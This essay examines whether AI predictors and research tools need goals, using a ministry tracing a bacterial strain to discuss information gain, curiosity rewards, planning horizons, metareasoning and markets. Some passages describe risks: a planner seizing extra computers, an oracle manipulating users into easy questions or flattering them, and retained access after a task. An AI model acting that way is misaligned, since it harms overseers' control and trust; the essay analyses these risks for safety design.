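If answers keep getting cheaper, good questions will become scarcer than answers. Answering all 50 physics problems cost less than $150, and the physicists' time spent writing them surely cost more. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI systems can take over safety research tasks that have a number to improve, while people still decide which numbers are worth improving and why. On this view, automation gives researchers more time for those decisions.

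This could go wrong in two ways, the first of which is delay. If the officials need twenty versions of their question before they get to farms, and they meet once a fortnight, the process takes forty weeks even if each answer arrives in minutes. The ministry can shorten this by holding meetings more often or letting one official run the whole exchange. For many problems, keeping the decision with people is worth the delay.

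When answers are cheap, people can also afford to ask poor questions. An official who can get a competent answer for $3 doesn't need much reason to suspect farms before asking about them, and can ask about water, imported meat and hospital laundry the same afternoon. Asking many questions replaces some of the skill of problem finding. This works only when existing data can settle the matter, because better software doesn't make it cheaper to swab pigs. The system also still has to interpret each question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wanted. If he's right, officials will spend part of the time they save on explaining what they want.

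The second danger is that nobody ever thinks of the right question, in which case more meetings won't help. The officials could get excellent answers about hospitals for years without anything seeming to go wrong.

### Asking an oracle what to ask

The official could ask the oracle "What should I ask?", but it can't look up an answer, because "should" depends on a standard the official hasn't given. It can answer a narrower question: "If the ministry looked into both farms and hospital laundry, which would its officials say a year later had been more useful?" The answer is a prediction about people, and in principle a system could make it without having a goal about which topic the ministry picks.

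To do this well, the system would need to know what the officials already know, what they can do and what they are trying to achieve. Taylor's librarians tried to find out roughly the same things. If the officials disagree, the system would need to keep their views separate. It could report that an official who counts future patients equally with present ones would want to know about farms, while one concerned with this winter would do better to ask about spare beds. Such an answer would be of some use even if the ministry had not settled its values.

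The system would also need candidates. A low-bandwidth oracle can't supply them, because people write the list it chooses from, but LawZero's Explainer or an imitator of human writing could. The Predictor could then estimate how useful the officials would find each item. *TASTE* measures a similar ability, but with the candidates already supplied. If the 60% carried over to the ministry, officials who followed the model's advice on a hundred choices between two lines of work would take the worse one about forty times. An experienced researcher would do so about 23 times.

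Checking the answers is harder still. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. But if nobody reads its suggestion to investigate farms, nobody investigates them, and there is no verdict to compare the suggestion with. The ministry would need an automatic system that commissioned the investigation without telling any official where the idea had come from. Rewarding the oracle for what officials say after taking its advice is simpler, but it would also reward questions that flatter them or change their minds about what is useful. LawZero's rule against training on the consequences of answers forbids this kind of reward.

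The remaining option is for the system to learn from the past, as LawZero would prefer. It could study cases in which people recorded what they asked, what they found and what they later wished they had asked. Histories of science and inquiries into disasters contain some of these. But researchers mostly publish the question they ended up with and write as if they had started with it. The ministry's own files, for example, probably hold dozens of reports on hospital prescribing but none on why it never asked about pigs.

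## Does deciding what to investigate next require a goal?

Suppose somebody at the ministry asks whether most cases of strain K come from farms. The question is now fixed, but the files don't contain the answer, so someone or something has to choose whether to swab pigs, review patients' histories or compare bacterial genomes. LawZero's Predictor would only report the probability that most cases come from farms. A system that looks for evidence seems to be pursuing something, and critics of goal-free AI could call that a goal.

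### Inquiry as an activity with an aim

Most philosophers who write about inquiry would agree with the critics that it has an aim. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce described inquiry as a struggle that begins with the irritation of doubt and ends when the doubt does, and concluded that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion". John Dewey, in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), held that situations as well as minds can be unsettled, and described inquiry as the controlled transformation of an unsettled situation into a settled one. By either account the Predictor isn't inquiring, because it works the same way whether the probability it gives is 50% or 99%.

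Jane Friedman argues in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that no set of actions amounts to inquiry without the right aim. An actor preparing for a role could follow a detective on a bank robbery case all day, knock on the same doors and make the same calls, without caring who robbed the bank. In another of her cases, the fictional detective Inspector Morse has committed a murder himself and investigates it to avoid suspicion. He asks the usual questions, but he isn't trying to find out who did it. She concludes that an inquirer needs an attitude directed at settling a question, such as curiosity or wondering.

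That is a much narrower aim than an outcome goal. The detective has to aim at finding out who robbed the bank, but she needn't prefer any particular culprit. She may not even need to be curious. Daniel C. Friedman's *Intentions and Inquiry* (2024) describes a scientist who runs experiments to answer a question her employer assigned, though she has no interest in it. Friedman counts her as an inquirer because she intends to answer the question. If he's right, someone else can supply the aim of an inquiry, and that aim ends when the inquirer has the answer.

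He also suggests telling a real inquirer from Morse by watching what each does as conclusive evidence comes within reach. An inquirer keeps collecting it, while Morse covers it up. Engineers could check a machine the same way without settling whether it has attitudes. If a system always passes over the best available test when that test is likely to implicate the farms, it is probably working towards something other than the answer.

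### Believing well and looking well

In a second paper, *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Jane Friedman argues that the norms for settling a question can conflict with the norms for believing on evidence. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek verb meaning to seek.) She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could instead be learning about the people walking past, or drawing conclusions from things she already knows. The usual norms for belief permit her to form any belief for which she has excellent evidence. But anyone who wants to answer a question ought to do what answering it requires, and here that is ignoring nearly everything except the windows. The norms for settling a question therefore forbid her to form a belief about a passer-by that the norms for belief permit.

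One reply is that the two norms differ in kind. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, points out that someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has an ordinary practical reason to go shopping, not a special gastronomic one. Likewise, wanting knowledge gives a person practical reasons to seek it. If those reasons counted as epistemic, people would sometimes have an epistemic reason to eat a sandwich, since hungry people inquire badly. On this view, the conflict at Grand Central is the familiar one between what the evidence supports and what is useful to do. Falbo accepts that a detective who isn't trying to solve the crime isn't inquiring, though she notes that Jane Friedman has since questioned whether inquiry has a built-in aim.

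Whichever label is right, forming beliefs from evidence and gathering evidence are separate skills. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, describes Thomas Kelly's example of an agent that believes exactly what its evidence supports but is extremely bad at getting evidence. The Predictor would be much like that agent. An accuracy objective can train a system to use its existing records well, but it won't train the system to send someone to a farm to collect new ones.

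Steglich-Petersen himself thinks that both kinds of reason come from the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. He adds that merely wanting an answer isn't enough. Wanting to know how many blades of grass are on the lawn doesn't give someone a good reason to spend the afternoon counting them. Similarly, a search for the source of strain K is worth making because the ministry has a reason to want the answer, and the system doing it doesn't need a reason of its own.

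### Expected information gain

Statisticians have a standard rule for choosing what to look at next, which goes back to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The expected information gain of an experiment e about a question Q is the uncertainty now, less the average uncertainty afterwards:

EIG(e) = H(Q) − Σₒ P(o | e) · H(Q | o, e)

Here o runs over the possible results, and H is entropy, −Σ P(q) log₂ P(q), which measures uncertainty in bits. H is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain.

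Suppose farms and hospitals are equally likely sources. Swabbing pigs would identify the right one 90% of the time, reducing the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. A telephone survey of doctors would be right 60% of the time and gain 0.03 bits. Counting the tiles on a ward floor would gain nothing. But if the swabs cost $50,000 and the survey $1,000, the survey would gain nearly three times as much information per dollar, so a system that divides information gain by cost would start with the survey.

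The formula treats both answers the same way. The swabs would still score 0.53 if "farms" and "hospitals" were swapped throughout the calculation, so a system that ranks tests this way needs no preference about who is to blame or whether infections fall. But it has more than an accuracy objective. It selects actions by how much they will probably reduce uncertainty, so its search is goal-directed. When an official supplies the question and the search ends with the answer, that goal is assigned.

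Such a search is safer when its target is a fact about the past, such as where last year's infections came from, because no experiment can alter it. If the target were the number of infections next year, a system that controlled a hospital could become nearly certain of the answer by admitting nobody. The formula also leaves out harm, so it doesn't rule out feeding strain K to volunteers, which might be the most informative test of how the strain spreads. People therefore still have to decide which tests the system may consider.

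Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested how much the rule helps language models ask questions. They used a version of Battleship in which a captain has 40 shots to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board and can ask a partner, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes-or-no questions. At each turn, a language model suggested several questions. A program then checked each one against a sample of possible boards and asked the one with the highest expected information gain, usually one whose answer would be "yes" on about half the boards. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, so no question could gain more than 0.53 bits, the same amount as the pig swabs.

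The questions improved a great deal, but the play hardly did. In games played by a small model, Llama-4-Scout, the share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. A targeting score from 0 to 1, which rewards hitting ships and not wasting shots, rose by less than 0.03 for both Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. Grand and colleagues suggest that these weaker models couldn't turn the information into good shots.

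Scores rose sharply when the program also picked the square most likely to hold a ship and decided when to ask. It asked a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, was higher than the current chance. With a 50% chance of a hit, for instance, it would ask a question expected to raise the chance to 60%, since 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. With all three changes, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it won about 82% of its comparisons with human players on the same boards.

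The models tested date from 2025, and the strongest, GPT-5, gained little from better questions or shots. The result still shows a limit of the formula, which counts every bit of information about the board equally. Some bits were more useful because the aim was to sink ships, and the rules of the game supplied that aim. For the ministry, information is useful if it could change a policy, and somebody has to tell the system which policies are open to change.

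### Curiosity without a question

Some designers reward an agent for learning itself, without giving it a question to answer. In the simplest version, the agent gets more reward the worse its predictions are, so it seeks out whatever it doesn't yet understand. A well-known failure is that an agent in a maze may find a television showing random static and stay there for ever, because it can never predict the next picture and so keeps getting rewarded. At the ministry, such an agent might keep studying the number plates in the car park because it can't predict which will come next.

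A common remedy is to reward improvement in place of surprise. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for curious AI systems, uses a version of this idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber:

reward = L(old model) − L(new model)

L is the model's prediction error on a recent stretch of observations, measured before and after the model is updated. The agent's reward is the drop in L. If the average error on pig swabs falls from 0.9 bits to 0.6, the agent gets a reward of 0.3. The error on coin flips stays at 1 bit however many the agent watches, so it gets no reward for watching them. It also gets no reward for patterns it has already mastered.

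Rewarding learning progress deals with the problem of static but not with relevance, since an agent can keep making progress at something pointless, as Zhang and colleagues found with their silverware example. It also changes the kind of goal involved, because the agent now favours futures in which it learns more about anything, and no answer would end that pursuit. Csaky expects such an agent to put effort into better sensors, tools and computing power whenever those would speed up its learning. Tests of this hypothesis have been proposed but there are no results yet. The reasoning is sound, though, and it means that curiosity without a particular question is a standing outcome goal.

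### When the best next step reveals nothing

Even when the question is fixed, a system that chooses steps by the information they yield can miss the most useful one. For example, building a microscope reveals nothing about cells until somebody looks through it. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove that any planner that values a step only by the information it will yield within a fixed number of steps can fail in this way.

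Suppose the ministry wants to be 95% confident about whether farms are the main source, starting from 50%. It could take either of two routes:

- **Reviews.** For $1,000, staff review a patient's history and judge the source. Each review is right 55% of the time.
- **Building.** The ministry pays $5,000 for an agreement with farmers, which allows it to spend $5,000 collecting samples from their pigs, which it needs before it can spend $5,000 calibrating a genetic test. None of this provides any information about the source. A final comparison of strains then costs $1,000 and settles the question.

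Now take a planner that looks two steps ahead and ranks any information above none. The proof runs as follows:

1. The comparison is four steps away, so it lies beyond the planner's horizon.
2. Within two steps, buying the agreement is indistinguishable from spending $5,000 on nothing. Both yield no information, so both get the same score.
3. A review yields a little information, so it scores higher and the planner chooses it.
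4. After the review, the comparison is still four steps away. The planner repeats the calculation, chooses another review, and never buys the agreement.

The planner does get its answer eventually, at a price. If a review is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the ministry will accept a chance ε of being wrong, the average number of reviews N satisfies

N ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε) / [γ · ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))]

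With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the top is 2.65 and the bottom is 0.0201, so the ministry needs about 132 reviews. They cost $132,000, against $16,000 for the building route. The gap depends heavily on how good the reviews are:

| Accuracy of one review | Average cost of reviews, at least | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $5,000 | $16,000 |
| 60% | $33,000 | $16,000 |
| 55% | $132,000 | $16,000 |
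| 50.5% | $13.2 million | $16,000 |

A planner that looked four steps ahead would find the cheaper route, but it would miss it again if the chain had a fourth purchase. Any fixed horizon is too short for some chain, and the waste grows without limit as the reviews become less accurate. In a variant where all the reviews may share the same bias, and the planner never chooses to build when the scores are tied, it may never reach 95%, however many reviews it orders.

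Occasional random action doesn't reliably help, because most things a ministry could buy lead nowhere. Hassoon and Dredze ran simulations in which two builds unlocked the decisive measurement and cheap measurements were nearly useless. One planner acted at random a tenth of the time. With 64 useless builds on offer at each stage, it completed 24 builds on average, most of them useless, and failed in all ten runs.

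Their own planner works back from the question. It identifies what the decisive measurement requires, calculates the lowest cost of getting it, adds the likely cost of the measurements, and compares the total with the cost of answering directly. In 100 simulated worlds it always found the right answer, at an average cost of 9.2 units. A planner that maximised immediate information gain per unit of cost used up its budget of 30 in every world without reaching the required confidence. The question-directed planner also made only the two builds it needed, however many useless ones were available, and none where low-cost measurements were good enough. An agent rewarded for widening its own options would not have the same reason to avoid useless builds.

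Hassoon and Dredze designed their cases to defeat short-sighted planners, and they don't claim that real scientific problems often contain long chains of this kind. To find out, they suggest checking past discoveries to see whether researchers had to build several things before any of them was useful. Their proof assumes that building something yields no information, but staff who collect samples on a farm might well notice how the farmer stores the feed. Their planner also received a complete map of which purchases unlock which measurements, which real researchers seldom have. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that has read about microscopes and recommends building one for that reason, or cases in which researchers must invent a new concept before they can state the right hypothesis.

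### An aim that ends with the answer

The theorem gives some support to Soares's view that hard problems call for persistence, since a planner may have to pay for several steps that bring no immediate return. But the question-directed planner persists only to reach an answer. It has no preference about whether the farms are guilty, and no reason to continue once the ministry has its 95%. It doesn't have to act either, since it could display the whole chain of steps with their costs, as Karnofsky's tool would, and let officials approve each purchase.

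Such a search may still acquire many resources. Tallinn's worry about hardware applies here, because a planner that minimizes a cost function could recommend taking over more computers, or take them over itself if it had the access. This requires only that more computers would help answer the question and that the cost function leaves something out, not that the planner desires power. If the function doesn't count the use of the hospitals' computers at night, the plan it ranks best may well use all of them.

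How much the planner acquires also depends on how confident it must be in its answer. Suppose the genetic comparison required a $200,000 laboratory instead of the three small purchases. At 95% confidence, the planner would not build the laboratory, because reviews would cost only about $132,000. If an official asked for 99.9999%, the reviews would cost at least $688,000 and the planner would build it. An official who raises the required confidence as a precaution may not realise that this will happen. A fixed budget guards against this better than a well-chosen question does.

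The resources acquired for an investigation also outlast it. Once the ministry knows where strain K came from, the assigned goal no longer applies, but the agreement with the farmers, the samples and the genetic test remain. This is useful if the ministry controls them. If the planning system holds the laboratory passwords and computing accounts, someone has to remember to revoke its access.

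## Does deciding what to compute imply a utility function?

Even a system that can't act on the outside world has to decide how to use its computing time. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* starts from the fact that no system can run every computation that might be relevant, so it has to choose among them. LawZero's Predictor also has to make this choice, although it only returns probabilities. Yudkowsky had this kind of choice in mind when he argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. If he was right, no predictor running on a finite computer can be free of goals.

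### Putting a price on thinking

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. The first ignores the resources that thinking uses. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his definition of the second as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1968 he proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory between 1988 and 1991 and tried it on a program that plays the board game Othello.

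Their theory, rational metareasoning, treats each computation as an action. Its benefit is the improvement it is expected to bring to a later decision:

VOC(c) = Σ P(b′ | c) · maxₐ U(a | b′) − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC(c) is the value of computation c. The system's current beliefs are b, and b′ ranges over the beliefs it might have after running c. U(a | b) is the expected value of giving answer a under beliefs b. The system runs whichever computation has the highest value and stops when no computation has a value above zero.

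Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that hospitals are the main source of strain K and a 40% chance that farms are. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering "hospitals" now is worth 0.60. The system could first run a simulation that identifies the right source 80% of the time. Following the simulation's result would then be worth 0.80. If it costs 0.05 to run,

VOC = 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.15

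and the system should run it. At a cost of 0.25 the value falls to −0.05, and the system should answer at once.

These results also depend on what each kind of error costs. In 100 cases like this one, the simulation would point to farms 44 times, 32 of them rightly and 12 wrongly. Now suppose the ministry adds a penalty for wrongly blaming farms, because farmers could lose their livelihoods:

| Penalty for wrongly blaming farms | Value of answering after the simulation | VOC at a cost of 0.05 |
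|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

With a penalty of 2, answering "farms" in those 44 cases would earn 32 points and lose 24, leaving 8, while answering "hospitals" would earn 12. No result could change the system's answer, so running the simulation would be a waste. The evidence and the simulation are the same in every row, so whoever sets the penalty also affects what the system computes.

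The value of a computation can depend on an option that it doesn't examine. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that fits the ministry. A farm ban will either lose or gain $1.5 million, and a hospital reform will gain either $0.25 million or $1.75 million, with even odds in both cases. Studying either policy to learn its true figure costs $0.2 million. If the only other option is to do nothing, the best plan is to study the farm ban first. If the ministry could instead buy rapid tests with a known benefit of $1 million, it should study the hospital reform first. Learning that the reform would gain only $0.25 million is now more useful, because the ministry could buy the tests instead.

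Thinking about a bad option is also much safer than trying it. For example, a system can simulate a disastrous hospital policy without harming any patients. Hay and colleagues criticise Go programs that choose what to simulate with methods designed for real trials, where every poor choice causes a real loss. These methods avoid moves that look weak, even though simulating a weak move takes no more computation than simulating a strong one. The rules that Hay and colleagues propose for choosing simulations did better in Go.

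### When to stop

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one unnecessarily could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If her breathing is failing and nobody treats her, her heart may stop. The doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold that depends on how bad each mistake would be. More computation helps only if it could move the program's estimate across that threshold, and the delay makes treatment less effective if she needs it.

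In a simple model from Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, the value of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), and each second of delay costs c. The program should stop when another second would gain only what it costs, which gives

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best computing time is 9.16 seconds. Doubling the delay penalty c reduces it to 2.23 seconds, and if c is 0.1 or more, the best time is zero.

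Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, an optimal system runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the strain K example without penalties, perfect information would raise the value from 0.6 to 1, so the limit is 0.4/0.05 = 8 simulations. If a right answer were worth 1,000 and the cost stayed the same, the limit would be 8,000. A system may therefore use far more computing power because somebody told it that the question was important. The limit applies only to the average, and Hay and colleagues describe a case in which the evidence can keep returning to a tie, so that a single run has no maximum length. That is a good reason to set a fixed cap on computation as well as a cost for each computation.

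Systems often stop too early when they use the common shortcut of assuming that the next computation will be the last. Suppose a system is 90% sure that the answer is "hospitals". One simulation that points to farms would leave it 69% sure, so it would still answer "hospitals", and under the shortcut the simulation has no value. Two such results in a row would change its answer. Planning to run a second simulation whenever the first points to farms raises the expected value of the answer by 0.028. If each simulation uses compute worth 0.01, the plan uses about 0.013 worth on average, so the first simulation is worth running.

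All these calculations rely on the system's beliefs about what a computation might reveal. If it is certain that farms are irrelevant, it will value every computation about farms at zero or less, so it will never run the one that could correct that belief.

### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin describes the resulting regress, in which a decision-maker must settle whether they have considered enough alternatives and which decision rule to apply, then how to settle those questions, and so on. The problem is also practical, since, as Russell and Subramanian point out, choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

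Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers the regress by continuing it beyond every finite level. He arrives at a model of all the options an agent perceives, including every way of refining its perceptions. The agent then picks the best option it perceives, so the idea of choosing an optimal decision procedure is at least consistent. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that problems with infinitely many levels look little like those that limited agents face. On his view, each level is a separate question with its own answer, people probably face only the first few, and it may be best not to deliberate at the twelfth level at all. He adds that people may manage the second level largely through feelings about how their thinking is going, without calculation.

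Engineers have to end the regress somewhere, and they usually do it before the system starts work. Horvitz and Breese's formula for when to stop computing takes the same short time to solve (0.01 seconds in their example) however hard the problem is. Russell and Subramanian suggest choosing the program instead of each computation. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine, given the range of problems it will be used on. The designer makes that choice once, so the program doesn't have to calculate whether each step is worth taking.

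A system can also learn a policy from practice. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) uses a method that relies on the fact that the value of continuing to think lies between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information. In the example with 90% confidence, those limits are 0 and 0.1, and the pair of simulations is worth 0.028 before counting the computation they use. The paper reports that the learned policies performed close to the best possible and were still worthwhile after counting the time they took to run.

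These solutions separate the utility function from the system that runs. A rule to stop after ten minutes doesn't contain a utility function, even if the engineer used one to choose ten minutes.

### Language models that ration their thinking

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. One way to train a model to ration those steps is to reward it for a right answer and subtract a small charge for each token:

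reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − price × tokens

Suppose a model's chance of being right followed Horvitz and Breese's curve, with thousands of tokens in place of seconds. With a penalty of 0.04 per thousand tokens, the best length would be about 9,160 tokens, and the model would be right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.08, it would write 2,230 tokens and be right 20% of the time. Real curves will differ from this one and vary between questions, so developers have the model learn when to write more.

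*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which relates theories of how people monitor their own thinking to language models, distinguishes several forms of this problem. In the simplest, a system uses the features of a question to pick a way of thinking about it, and learns over many questions which choices work best. In planning, it chooses again after each step, with full access to what it has worked out so far. In other cases it must act on uncertain beliefs, and its starting beliefs become part of the problem. A model that starts nearly certain about hospitals will divide its effort differently from one that starts undecided.

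After training, the model doesn't need to calculate the value of each step. It can write more on the kinds of question where longer answers earned a higher reward in training. The developer's trade-off between length and answer quality still affects every answer, though officials don't see it. A company that pays for the computing may want short answers, while a ministry deciding whether to close farms would rather pay for longer ones. Letting the official choose the model's level of effort gives the ministry back some control over that trade-off.

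### What a consistent allocation reveals

There is a good argument that any system that spends its time efficiently has a utility function, even if nobody wrote one. Suppose a system has 100 hours to divide between a question about hospitals and one about farms, and after t hours on either question its error is 1/t. It spends 90 hours on hospitals and 10 on farms. A little more time on farms would then reduce the farm error 81 times as much as the same time on hospitals would reduce the hospital error. The split therefore makes sense only if an error about hospitals counts 81 times as much as an equal error about farms.

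The next week it gets two similar questions and spends 50 hours on each, as if the errors counted equally. Compare its total errors with what it could have achieved by splitting the time 70 to 30 in both weeks:

| | Total error on hospitals | Total error on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10, then 50 to 50 | 0.031 | 0.120 |
| 70 to 30 in both weeks | 0.029 | 0.067 |

The consistent split is better on both topics and uses the same number of hours for each. With curves like these, a system that wastes no time must behave as if it had a fixed exchange rate between errors, and a utility function can describe that rate. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved more generally that anyone whose choices under risk satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they were maximising expected utility.

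*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts deciding what to compute as a form of agency. It also warns that an intelligent tool will contain its own planners, which might discover dangerous intermediate steps while "planning how to plan" and then carry them out.

The opposing view is that these "as if" utility functions are too easy to find. Karnofsky granted that one would fit even Google Maps. A thermostat acts as if it preferred 20 degrees, and a cache, the small, fast memory for data a computer may soon need again, acts as if it valued quick retrieval. Such descriptions can help an engineer, but they give no reason to expect the cache to resist being cleared.

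The opposing view is right that the system need not have preferences over outcomes. The utility function in the example depends on the sizes of two errors and has no term for infections, farmers' incomes or what the ministry decides. Such a system could divide its time perfectly without favouring any policy. But the efficiency argument does show that the system has priorities. Even if its engineer never chose any weights, it treats hospitals as 81 times as important as farms, and the ministry might well object to that.

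The utility function in metareasoning can also cover more than errors. In the ventilator case, it covers the patient's survival and quality of life, and the program rates its computation by how much it helps her. That is a preference about the world, although her doctors assign it and it applies to one decision. The mathematics requires a utility function but works equally well if that function scores accuracy, so it can't show that a predictor must have preferences about outcomes.

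### Accuracy on which questions?

For LawZero's Predictor, the weights given to different questions would make no difference if computing power were unlimited. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the ideal posterior on every query, so the same perfect Predictor would be best whether farm questions counted for half the total or a millionth of it. With limited computing power, better answers on one topic can mean worse answers on another, so the weights matter. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited computation to future work.

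Suppose that 99 queries in 100 are about hospitals and the rest are about farms, and that the Predictor's errors shrink as in the 100-hour example. Minimising the average error across queries would give hospitals about 91 hours and farms 9, leaving an error of 0.011 on hospitals and 0.11 on farms. Weighting the two topics equally would give each 50 hours and an error of 0.02. Neither result is neutral, because counting queries favours whatever officials already ask about, while the effect of equal weights depends on how someone divides up the topics. Splitting "farms" into "pigs" and "poultry", for example, would raise the share for farms from a half to two-thirds.

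Weighting questions has a different effect from weighting answers. Counting rainy days double raised the weather model's best forecast from 30%, the true chance of rain, to about 46%. If every forecast for one town counts double, whether or not it rains, the best forecast there is still 30%. The ministry can therefore ask for more care over farms without biasing the answer towards blaming them. This is good evidence that a predictor can prioritise some questions without preferring an outcome.

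But someone still has to set those priorities. In LawZero's argument, accuracy is relative to the queries people send, so users collectively set the weights without anyone choosing them. The answers can then change the weights, because a confident report about hospitals leads to more questions about hospitals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Bostrom's warning that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. Engineers would reward this manipulation if they kept whichever version of the system was most accurate on the questions people asked next. LawZero rules out that selection method by banning training signals that depend on the consequences of answers. A ministry could also publish its own weights and review them every year.

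The rule for when to stop can also contain a preference about answers. Suppose the strains really come from farms, and each simulation is right 80% of the time. A single simulation would point to hospitals 20% of the time. Suppose the scaffold accepts "hospitals" at once but reruns the simulation whenever it points to farms, up to a total of three runs, and reports only the last result. It will report farms only if all three runs point to them, which has a 51% chance (0.8³). The scaffold would tell the ministry "hospitals" 49% of the time instead of 20%, even though each simulation is as accurate as before.

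Engineers can test for this by swapping "farms" and "hospitals" throughout a problem and checking whether the system's effort changes to match. If it still spends longer questioning results that blame farms, something in the system favours one answer. That may be what the ministry wants, since wrongly closing farms would do serious harm. If so, officials should write the penalty down as a number that vets, farmers and patients can see and argue about.

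## Markets and scientific communities as groups without a common goal

Officials can write down one penalty and let people debate it, but nobody could do that for every choice in an economy. Bakers still order about the right amount of flour, and chemists don't all work on the same molecule even though no one assigns their topics. If groups of people can find what matters when no member has the overall aim, a collection of bounded AI services might do so too.

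### What a buyer of tin needs to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner could never gather all the facts an economy depends on. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to combine items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that a planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

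That person has much the same difficulty as Dennett's robots. Hayek accepted that almost anything in the world might affect the right decision, and his solution was the price. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. A company that makes cans can compare the new price with the prices of other materials and use less tin, without knowing why the price rose. When many companies switch to substitutes, the prices of those rise too, so people who have never heard of the mine also adjust. Hayek compared a producer following prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

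Prices greatly reduce what each person has to consider, but they guide only people who already want something. Hayek described the economic problem as using resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

### Traders that bid at random

Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market needs its traders to have goals of their own. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the work grew out of a course he taught after the 1987 stock market crash, which the press had blamed on computerised trading. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly his students, traded an unnamed good on linked computers. Each seller had a private list of costs, such as $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second, and each buyer had a private list of values. Anyone could name a price at any time, and they traded when a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price.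 Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the traders soon settled close to that range.

Gode and Sunder then replaced them with 12 copies of a program whose strategy took one line of code. As a seller, it offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory, didn't learn and wasn't programmed to maximise profit.

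Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the total gain from trades divided by the largest gain possible. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and a seller can supply it for $50, their trade adds $70 to the total at any price they agree on. Efficiency falls if they fail to trade, or if a buyer who values the unit less gets it first. The random traders reached about 99%, virtually the same as the human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for the bug they assumed had caused this, and found several, but none that changed the result.

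*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the experiment, published in 1993, covered five patterns of supply and demand and a second kind of random trader that was free to make losses. Markets of those traders reached no more than about 90% efficiency. The no-loss rule helps because it stops buyers from bidding more than they value a unit, so units tend to go to the buyers who value them most. A program that values a unit at $150 will bid above $80 about 47% of the time, but one that values it at $90 will do so only 11% of the time.

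Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget limit imposed by the market, and concluded that the market's rules produce the efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market stops buyers from bringing more money than the goods are worth to them. Its organisers would have to discover every buyer's private value and confiscate the surplus. The rule instead governs the traders' behaviour, since it makes them refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices never settle in markets with random traders, where the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people.

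Their first objection matters more for AI services. The programs have no goals, but each has a number that represents how much somebody wants the good, and a rule against acting contrary to it. The experiment is strong evidence that traders can serve people's goals without having any of their own. It is also evidence that the bids have to reflect people's valuations, because the market did much worse when they didn't.

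### Scientists who watch one another's results

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) regarded the market as a special case of a broader kind of coordination. He imagined hiring helpers to finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper took an equal share of the pieces to work on alone, few pieces in any share would fit together. If the helpers worked in sight of one another, each could watch for the next piece that the others' progress made it possible to place. Scientists do this by reading one another's publications. Polanyi thought that scientists isolated from one another would soon run out of problems worth working on.

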